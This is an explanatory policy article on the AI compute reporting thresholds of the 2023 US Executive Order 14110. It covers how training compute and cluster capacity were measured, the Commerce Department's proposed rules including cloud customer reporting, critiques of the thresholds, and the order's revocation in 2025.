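# The Compute Reporting Thresholds of the 2023 US Executive Order on AI and Their Revocation

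## What the 2023 order asked AI developers to report

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), runs to 36 pages and gives federal agencies tasks on subjects including biological weapons, hiring and privacy. In a short passage, section 4.2(a), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing very large AI models and from owners of very large computing clusters, which are sets of machines networked to work on one task. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

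Before the order, the government had only voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments on AI safety on 21 July 2023, which the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that it was preparing an executive order.

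The companies' promises included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, guarding unreleased models against theft, and working toward sharing information about risks with governments and one another. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry's current best. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of the current best. Whether a new model was "overall more powerful" was a matter of judgement, and only fifteen companies had made the commitments. The administration described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

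### What an executive order can and cannot do

A President needs legal authority to turn promises into obligations. An executive order is a written directive, usually addressed to the agencies of the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction from the research service of the US Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated. Orders on domestic matters seldom rest on the Constitution alone. A President can therefore tell an agency how to use authority that Congress has granted, but cannot create statutory authority by signing an order.

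The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which dates from the Korean War. In 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. Courts have since relied on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a President's power is strongest where Congress has authorised the action, uncertain where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest where the President acts against Congress's will.

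Biden based the AI reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the President powers over industry for the national defense, including a power to demand information (section 705). Richards uses the same Act as an example of delegated power. Trump invoked it in April 2020 in an order meant to keep meat and poultry processors running during the pandemic. It was debatable whether the Act covered AI developers. A company challenging the demand in court would ordinarily have sued the officials enforcing it, because courts do not review a President's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act.

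Orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they are not legally required to join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it by order in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. Congress can give an order's contents a firmer legal basis by writing them into a statute, but it did not do so for Biden's reporting scheme.

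### Training compute

Section 4.2 measures training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. An AI model of the kind at issue contains billions of weights, the numbers that help determine what it produces in response to an input. Training uses arithmetic to run data through the model and adjust the weights, repeatedly, until the outputs improve. The order counts both integer operations, which involve only whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which use the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

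Operations per second, by contrast, measure how fast a machine can work. A cluster running continuously at a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth as fast would need just under four months. In practice both would take longer, because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum speed throughout a training run.

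A developer can cross the model threshold on machines that fall below the cluster threshold, given enough time, and the owner of a cluster can exceed the cluster threshold without ever having trained a large model on it.

Developers can count operations in different ways. Many chips multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and a developer who counts that step as one operation gets roughly half the total of one who counts it as two. The order did not specify which count to use. It also did not define training, although developers usually train a model in several stages, first on a large amount of general data and then on smaller amounts chosen to shape its behaviour. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the reporting programme, addressed both gaps in a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have counted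 the combined step as two operations and the later stages as part of training.

### What section 4.2(a) required

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to put the reporting requirements in place. BIS sent AI developers a mandatory survey on 26 January. On 29 January, the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had finished all of the order's 90-day tasks.

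The first set of duties applied to companies developing, "or demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of weights or similar parameters, is useful across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if it has safeguards against such uses. Much of this definition requires judgement, so the order added numerical criteria, called the technical conditions, to decide which models a company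 had to report. Commerce could replace the numbers later.

A company that met the conditions had to give the government three kinds of information, "on an ongoing basis".

First, companies had to report any current or planned work on training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". Because the duty covered plans, the government could learn of a model before it existed. It would also learn whether an intruder might be able to tamper with the model during training.

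Companies also had to report who owned the finished weights, who possessed them and how they were protected. The owner and the possessor can be different, for instance where a developer keeps its model on another company's servers. The order singled out the weights because anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the system without repeating the training, and can try to remove its safeguards. The companies had already acknowledged this risk in July 2023, when they promised to restrict staff access to unreleased weights and set up programmes to detect insider threats.

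The third kind of information was the results of red-team testing, which means structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous capabilities in an AI system. Companies were to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, and to describe what they had done in response to meet safety objectives. There was a problem of timing here. NIST had 270 days to produce its guidance, until late July 2024, and the reporting requirements were due six months earlier. Biden filled the gap with an interim list of subjects:

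- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or propagate itself

Most of this list came from the July 2023 commitments. In the White House text, the companies promised to give "significant attention" in their own testing to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and the control of physical systems, and self-replication. They also promised to test for bias and discrimination, which the interim list omits.

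The red-team clause probably required companies to report test results but let them decide whether to test. The interim wording covers the results of any testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests on biological weapons had no results to report on that subject. It is less clear whether the clause would have required companies to test once NIST's guidance existed, since it refers to a model's performance in "relevant" testing without saying that anyone must do that testing. The July commitments went further, because the companies promised to test.

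The second set of duties, on computing clusters, was shorter and applied to more kinds of people and organizations. It covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", so a university or a private investor could fall under it as well as an AI company. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report this, including the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The order did not require cluster owners to report what they used the machines for. An owner that was also developing a dual-use foundation model had to make both kinds of report.

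Section 4.2(a) required only reporting, even from developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model, they did not have to wait for the government to respond to a report, and the section did not cap how much computing anyone could use. A company whose tests found an alarming capability had to disclose the result and describe any measures it had taken, but the section attached no further consequence to the finding. The reports went to the government and not to the public, whereas in July 2023 the companies had promised to publish accounts of their models' capabilities and limitations.

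In section 4.2(c), Biden also told Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. This programme was separate from the reports that American developers had to make about their own work, though the two are easy to confuse. It used the same numerical thresholds, but it rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and was aimed at malicious hacking from abroad. Commerce had published a draft of the regulations by the end of January 2024.

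### Chronology

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issued its mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.
- 11 September 2024: BIS published a proposed rule that would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports, and invited comments until 11 October.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked the order. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda on the list in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).
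- 23 January 2025: In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that uses the figure of 10^26 operations.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models.
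- 2 June 2026: Trump signed the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which called for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any authority for a mandatory licensing requirement.

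## The 10^26 threshold for AI models

Biden's order set two tests for which AI models a company had to report. Section 3(k) defined a dual-use foundation model, largely by what the model can do. Section 4.2(b) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Biden intended these thresholds to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept 10^26 in the rule it proposed in September 2024.

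### How the definition and the number fit together

Section 3(k) combines features of a model's design, such as broad training data and tens of billions of parameters, with dangerous capabilities. Such a model also "generally uses self-supervision", which means it learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word of a document, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

A developer can tell from a plan whether a model will have the design features, but not whether it will have the capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper published three months before the order, concluded that there was no rigorous way to tell before training whether a model would have dangerous capabilities. Developers do plan their training compute carefully, for both technical and financial reasons. Since the order required companies to report planned work, they needed a test they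 could apply to a plan, and the 10^26 threshold was such a test.

The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. Section 4.2(b), in the Federal Register text, required Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until then, Commerce had to require reports for "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The simplest reading is that a company would treat a model above this threshold as a potential dual-use foundation model and would not have to report one below it.

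The reporting duty applied even to a company that had only shown an intent to develop a model, but the interim test covered a model that "was trained". Read literally, the test would not have covered any model until its training had passed 10^26 operations, and the duty to report plans would have been pointless. The parallel test for foreign cloud customers covered a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations. That wording suits a planned run better, but the test also required the customer to use a cluster above the cluster threshold.

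BIS does not seem to have taken the literal view. It sent its January 2024 survey to companies planning such models as well as those already developing them. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations at the time, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have removed the problem, because it covered training runs that a developer planned to conduct within the next six months.

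The words "any model" also make the threshold's scope unclear. A model that only generates video could be trained with more than 10^26 operations and still fall outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model, because it may not be applicable across a wide range of contexts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) raises a similar doubt about whether image and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora count as general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. BIS did not fully resolve the question for the American scheme. The introduction to its proposed rule described the trigger as a "dual-use foundation model training run", but the regulation itself refers to "any AI model training run". Only the regulation would have bound companies, so the video model's developer would probably have had to notify BIS, even though the questions that followed would mostly have concerned dual-use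 foundation models.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A company training a large language model can estimate its compute in advance with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, where tokens are the words and fragments of words into which developers divide text. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses this approximation to compare models whose developers have published their parameter and token counts.

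Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example from the period. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives the model's size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That agrees with the total Meta reports and is 38 per cent of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross 10^26 with a model of the same size, or a model of about 1.07 trillion parameters with the same data. A developer with a larger budget would more likely increase both, and raising each by a little over 60 per cent would have been enough.

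| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with more data (hypothetical) | 405 billion | 41 trillion | 10^26 | 100% |

The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters, those that a given token uses. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, would need about 4.7 × 10^24 operations to train on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens. That is an eighth of the operations used to train Llama, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters. Section 3(k) does not distinguish between total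 and active parameters, so a model's size under the definition can be a poor guide to how close its training compute is to the 10^26 threshold.

The factor of six assumes that a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, as BIS proposed. Counting them as one would halve Llama's total to 1.9 × 10^25. A model with a total between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 under BIS's proposal would therefore have fallen below the threshold if the pair had counted as one operation.

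Some press reports mistakenly described the threshold as a speed. The trade publication CIO Dive and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* both gave it as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the cluster threshold.

### Why 10^26

The order gives no reason for the number, and there seems to be no published official account of how the administration chose it. However, according to CIO Dive, a senior official told reporters that, as the official understood it, the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was set with the next generation of models in mind. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing on the order, told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that an official said the number was set to miss current models and would probably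 capture the next state-of-the-art ones.

These remarks fit the estimates available at the time. The research organization Epoch estimated that training GPT-4, then the most capable public model, took about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch also found that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months, a rate at which a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months. The remarks explain why the threshold had to be above GPT-4's training compute, but not why it was 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25.

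*Frontier AI Regulation* had already mentioned the number twice, both times as an example. One passage gives 10^26 operations as a possible threshold above which regulators could treat any foundation model as potentially dangerous. Another gives it as a possible limit for a blanket exemption, so that small companies and academics below it would know that the rules did not apply to them. The paper made no definite recommendation, but it described the advantages of a compute threshold: the test is simple and objective, a developer can apply it before training, and a company that can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. It is unclear whether the White House took the figure from this paper.

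The cost argument depends heavily on where the threshold is set. *Frontier AI Regulation* estimated that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reached $104 million by a separate calculation. Clark observed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that very few American companies had probably spent that much on a single training run, whereas many had spent more than $10 million, the approximate cost of 10^25 operations. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, a threshold that Clark thought would probably affect more companies than regulators expected.

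None of this ties 10^26 to a particular danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives probably the best reason for drawing a line near that number. It argues that GPT-4 could not design a biological weapon but a later model might, and that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so it makes sense to test models that exceed GPT-4's compute. This is a reason to look closely at models whose capabilities are not yet known, and it would support a threshold of 5 × 10^25 about as well. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the research nonprofit of the AI company Cohere, went further and argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, conceded to ABC News that the thresholds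 did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but considered compute the best measure available.

### The lower threshold for biological models

The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Biological sequences are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. The order does not explain the lower figure, but the concern was evidently biological weapons. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published the day after the signing, pointed to AI's success in predicting how proteins fold and suggested that a future system might predict how to make a virus more dangerous.

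Specialised biological models also used far less compute than the largest chatbots, so a threshold designed for chatbots would have missed them. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* identified one model that appeared to meet the biological threshold.

The lower threshold for biological models is also the best evidence that the compute threshold replaced the definition in section 3(k) rather than adding to it. A model trained mainly on protein sequences has not learned from broad data in any ordinary sense, and with enough data it can pass 10^23 operations with far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. If biological models also had to meet the definition, the lower threshold would have covered very few of them.

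At Clark's rate, reaching the 10^23 threshold for biological models costs about $100,000, so the argument that anyone above the 10^26 threshold can afford to comply does not apply to it. A university laboratory might well spend that much. Section 4.2(a) placed the reporting duty for models on "companies", which left the position of universities uncertain. BIS proposed a definition of "company" wide enough to include academic institutions and research centres, but its rule had no trigger for biological models and left them to a separate survey.

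Biden and BIS also did not define "primarily". If it means more than half, a developer could train a general model on many biological sequences and even more ordinary text and face only the 10^26 threshold. The test for foreign cloud customers had no lower threshold for biological data.

### What counts as training

Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations covers pre-training, in which Llama learned to predict text, but not post-training, which taught the model to follow instructions and improved particular skills such as coding. BIS would have counted both stages, because its proposed rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The rule's examples included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training.

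Counting post-training compute would have changed few models' totals in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Developers have since relied much more on post-training, including reinforcement learning that trains models to reason through problems. The model typically generates many attempts at a problem and learns from their scores. BIS did not say whether the operations used to generate these attempts would count, but its definition is probably broad enough to include them.

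The proposed rule was less clear about how to add up compute across training stages. The order's threshold applied to the compute used to train a *model*, which suggests a running total, while BIS's applied to a *training run* of more than 10^26 operations. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the result depends on whether the two stages count as one run, and BIS gave no instruction to combine them. Epoch AI describes the order's approach as summing compute across two stages, but the order does not state this explicitly either.

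The difference between the order's wording and BIS's also matters when one company builds on another's model. *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned that a developer could release a model just below a threshold and someone else could then train it past that threshold. The paper suggested minimal requirements for releasing the weights of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold. Under the order's wording, the second company would have a model above 10^26 operations even if its own contribution was small, whereas BIS's wording would require it to report only if its own run was that large.

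BIS's approach has an advantage when the original model is above the threshold and its weights are public. Understanding AI noted that requiring everyone who modifies such a model to test it could overwhelm small companies and the government with paperwork and testing, while exempting them could give malicious users an easy way around the rules. A trigger based on each run would in effect have exempted those who modify the model. BIS did not discuss this choice in its proposal.

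Synthetic data is training material produced by another model. Meta, for example, used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specifies whether any of the large model's operations count towards a smaller model's total. Generating the data may not add much, since a model of that size needs roughly 8 × 10^23 operations to process a trillion tokens, less than one per cent of the threshold. Leaving out the compute used to train the large model is a much larger omission, because the data would not exist without it. But if developers had to include all of that compute, a small model could cross the threshold because a very large one had written some of its training data.

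Developers can lower numerical precision by storing numbers in fewer binary digits, for example 8 instead of 16, and many chips then calculate about twice as fast. The order's definition of a floating-point operation has no minimum precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one. Integer operations count too. A developer therefore could not get under the threshold by lowering precision, although it could reach the threshold sooner and more cheaply. BIS proposed no adjustment for precision.

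Oddly, the definition counts any "mathematical operation or assignment", where an assignment means storing a value. Under a literal reading, multiplying two numbers, adding a third and storing the result would be three operations, whereas BIS would have counted two.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could meet every part of the definition in section 3(k), including the ability to help a non-expert make a weapon, and still fall below the interim threshold. Under the simplest reading of the order, its developer would not have had to report it. Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, another think tank, told Henshall that a threshold might encourage companies to get similar performance from less compute, particularly if they feared that reporting would expose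 trade secrets.

Companies have good reasons to train models with less computation regardless of the threshold, since computing is expensive. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, and a dangerous model is more likely to fall below a fixed threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed lowering the threshold by formula as new models did better on standard tests. Biden instead left revisions to the Commerce Department. That gave officials more freedom to respond to new evidence, but the threshold would stay the same until they acted.

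Commerce could change the criterion as well as the number, because Section 4.2(b) refers to "technical conditions" without requiring them to be about compute. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed instead covering models likely to be more capable than any that testing had already shown to be safe. Such a rule would adjust as the technology advanced, and it would cover fewer models as regulators learned which ones were harmless. But to apply it before training, officials would have to judge whether a new algorithm or a better dataset made a planned model riskier than a tested one, often using information that the developer considered highly sensitive.

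## The threshold for computing clusters

Biden's order required reports on large models and on the computing clusters that could train them. BIS explained in its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register that officials had to decide whether to stimulate the development of models for the defence industry. For that decision, they needed to know how many companies were developing such models, planned to, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so.

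Cluster reports could also have been a rough check on model reports, although neither Biden nor BIS gave this as a reason. A developer counts its own operations and decides whether a training run is over the threshold. A building with a hundred thousand chips is harder to overlook than a training run, and if its owner reported it while nobody reported a model, officials would have had grounds to ask who was using it.

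### The three conditions

The interim test is in section 4.2(b) of the order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A cluster had to meet three conditions:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
- data center networking of over 100 gigabits (billion bits) per second connected them "transitively"
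- they had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI"

The order does not define a datacenter. Companies often put several buildings on one campus, and an owner could argue that each was a separate datacenter.

The networking condition distinguishes a training cluster from a group of machines doing unrelated work, such as hosting websites. Machines training one model together have to exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. At 100 gigabits per second, copying the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B between machines takes about a minute. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Without that word, an owner could have argued that a large network was not a cluster because few of its machines connect directly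 to one another. The order does not specify whether the figure applies to each link or to all of a machine's links combined, which matters because a machine with eight chips may have eight links.

A cluster's theoretical maximum is the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's rating for each. A large training run can realistically achieve 40 per cent of that maximum, a share known as its utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, a cluster exactly at the threshold needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, against 11.6 days at full speed. The cluster threshold therefore covers hardware that could take a model past the 10^26 threshold in roughly a month. That may be why Biden paired the two numbers, but the order does not explain the choice.

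Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Their combined maximum is about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, a sixth of the cluster threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about six months. The developer would then have had to report a model trained with that much computation, even though the cluster itself was too small to require reporting.

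### The threshold in chips

The H100 was the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order. Nvidia rates the version that companies use in large clusters at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The number of chips that make up a reportable cluster depends on which rating the owner uses:

| Number format | H100s needed for 10^20 operations per second | With sparsity |
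|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 25,300 |

Sparsity doubles a chip's rated speed. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, an H100 can skip the multiplications that involve them, but Nvidia still counts those multiplications in the rated speed. Developers seldom train large models this way, but Nvidia's data sheet gives the doubled figures most prominently.

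The highest and lowest counts in the table differ by a factor of four, and the order does not specify which to use. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest rating, but "for training AI" suggests the speeds that developers can actually use in training. In 2023 those were mostly the speeds for 16-bit numbers, although Nvidia had designed the H100 to train with 8-bit numbers too. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would fall just short of the threshold at 16 bits and reach almost double it at 8 bits.

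Nvidia's ratings count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Treating the pair as one operation would double every chip count in the table.

### The revised test in the proposed rule

In September 2024 BIS proposed changes to all three conditions:

| | The 2023 order | The proposed reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One datacenter | No condition |
| Networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
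| Speed | 10^20 operations per second | Greater than 10^20, without sparsity |

Dropping the location condition would have extended the threshold to clusters whose machines are in different buildings or even cities, as long as the connections between them were fast enough. This was probably the most important change. It would also have settled whether a campus is one datacenter or several.

If the higher networking figure applies to each link, it would have excluded clusters with 200-gigabit links, which were common in systems built around the A100, Nvidia's previous chip. But a cluster would have needed about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, so the change would probably have excluded few clusters or none. Most large H100 clusters have 400-gigabit links, so the higher figure would not have excluded them.

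Excluding sparsity would have removed any cluster that reached the threshold only on the doubled ratings, such as one with 70,000 H100s whose owner counted at 16 bits. BIS did not settle whether to count at 16 or 8 bits, so that cluster could still have been over the threshold at 8. The change to "greater than" affects only a cluster with a maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second. It also clarifies the order's wording, which has no "at least" and, read literally, covers only that speed.

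BIS's rule would also have changed who had to report and when. It would have applied to American citizens, residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. An American company would therefore have had to report a cluster it held directly in another country. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, whereas the rule covered "coming into possession" of one. The owner of a cluster that was already running might therefore have had no new event to report, although BIS assumed in the rule's introduction that such owners would be covered.

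### Several sites, finished models and rented machines

Suppose a developer trains one model across two sites, each with 60,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, each site has a theoretical maximum of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, for a combined 1.2 × 10^20. Under the order, neither site is a reportable cluster. Under the proposed rule, the two might count as one, but the wording is inconsistent. The introduction refers to machines connected by "networking", while the regulatory text has "data center networking", and an owner could argue that a fibre line between two cities is not data center networking. Either way, the developer would have had to report the model if the training run exceeded 10^26 operations, because the model threshold has no hardware condition.

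The phrase "for training AI" would exempt a huge cluster used only to run finished models for customers if it described the owner's purpose. More likely it describes what the hardware can do, since it comes straight after "theoretical maximum computing capacity" and the duty applied to "potential" large-scale clusters. BIS's interest in companies with the hardware *necessary* to develop models supports that reading. Even so, some of these clusters would have fallen outside the test, because machines that answer customers' questions separately can use slower connections than machines that train a model together, and some chips can run models but not train them.

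A cloud provider that rented out a cluster above the threshold plainly possessed it and had to report it, even if the provider divided the capacity among hundreds of customers. A customer who rented a few thousand chips by the hour did not possess them in the ordinary sense of the word. BIS did not define possession, and it is less clear whether a developer possessed a cluster if it leased the whole cluster for years and ran it with its own staff. The order used the word "possess" rather than "own", so the developer and the cluster's owner might both have had to report the same machines.

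### Foreign customers of American cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) also covered rented computing, through a separate programme under which American cloud providers would have reported foreign customers who trained large models. The programme rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. Biden relied on an emergency over malicious hacking that dated from 2015. The Act suited a rule about foreign customers but would have been a poor basis for one about American developers working at home.

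The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined two programmes. The first, from an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, would have made providers verify their foreign customers' identities and would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts linked to hacking. The second came from Biden's order and dealt with AI training.

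AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text of the rule. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer".) A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction in which a foreign person could train a large model with capabilities useful for hacking. The duty depended on the provider's knowledge, but this included awareness of a high probability, and BIS could infer it from a provider's wilful avoidance of the facts. The report would have covered:

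- the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses
- the estimated number of operations and the start and end dates of the training run
- the type of chip
- the security of the model's weights, including any theft or other serious incident in the previous four years

Providers would also have had to collect the same reports from foreign companies that resold their services, and to cut off resellers that persistently failed to comply. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The reporting duty extended beyond ordinary rental. In one of the rule's examples, an American company that invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits has to report if it has reason to believe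 that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

Biden's interim test for these models had a hardware condition as well as the 10^26 figure, so a foreign customer could have avoided it by splitting a run between two smaller sites. BIS put no number in the proposed regulation. It planned to publish the technical conditions later and said only that they "may include" the compute used in pre-training.

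Business groups objected to this vagueness, among other things. In *Comment of NetChoice*, written for a trade association of online businesses, Szabo (2024) argued that such criteria would discourage legitimate research and that providers should report malicious conduct instead. That duty would be much narrower. Training a model is not malicious in itself, so the government would usually have heard about a dangerous model only after someone had misused it.

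The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raised more specific problems. Voci (2024), its vice president for cyber policy, pointed to the Stored Communications Act, which restricts providers from disclosing customer records without legal process or the customer's consent. Providers might have made consent a condition of service, but that would have done little to reassure foreign customers who already worried about American surveillance. Voci also objected that providers cannot see how customers train their models or protect them. This seems right for a customer that only rents machines, because the provider knows how many chips the customer has and for how long, but usually not what the customer does with them.

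Voci therefore proposed that providers report only the amount and type of computing, and only when a customer from a country of concern used a set amount, such as 10^26 operations, within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit was meant to exempt customers who pass the total gradually while doing other things, but it would also have let customers avoid being reported by renting fewer chips for longer. At the H100's 16-bit rating, a customer would have to rent about 13,000 chips for 90 days to have 10^26 operations available. A customer who rented 8,000 chips for five months would have slightly more computing in total but would not be reported.

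The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) suggested letting providers rely on customers' certifications about their models. This would make up for what providers cannot see, but only if customers are honest. Voci made a similar criticism of the identity checks, which depend on hackers giving truthful information about themselves.

Think tank researchers also had doubts. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) agreed with the aim but expected the measures to be ineffective. IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the rental of basic computing resources. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks despite their limitations, but advised BIS to delay the AI reporting until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. This was probably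 the most practical criticism, since a customer could avoid an American report by renting from a provider in another country.

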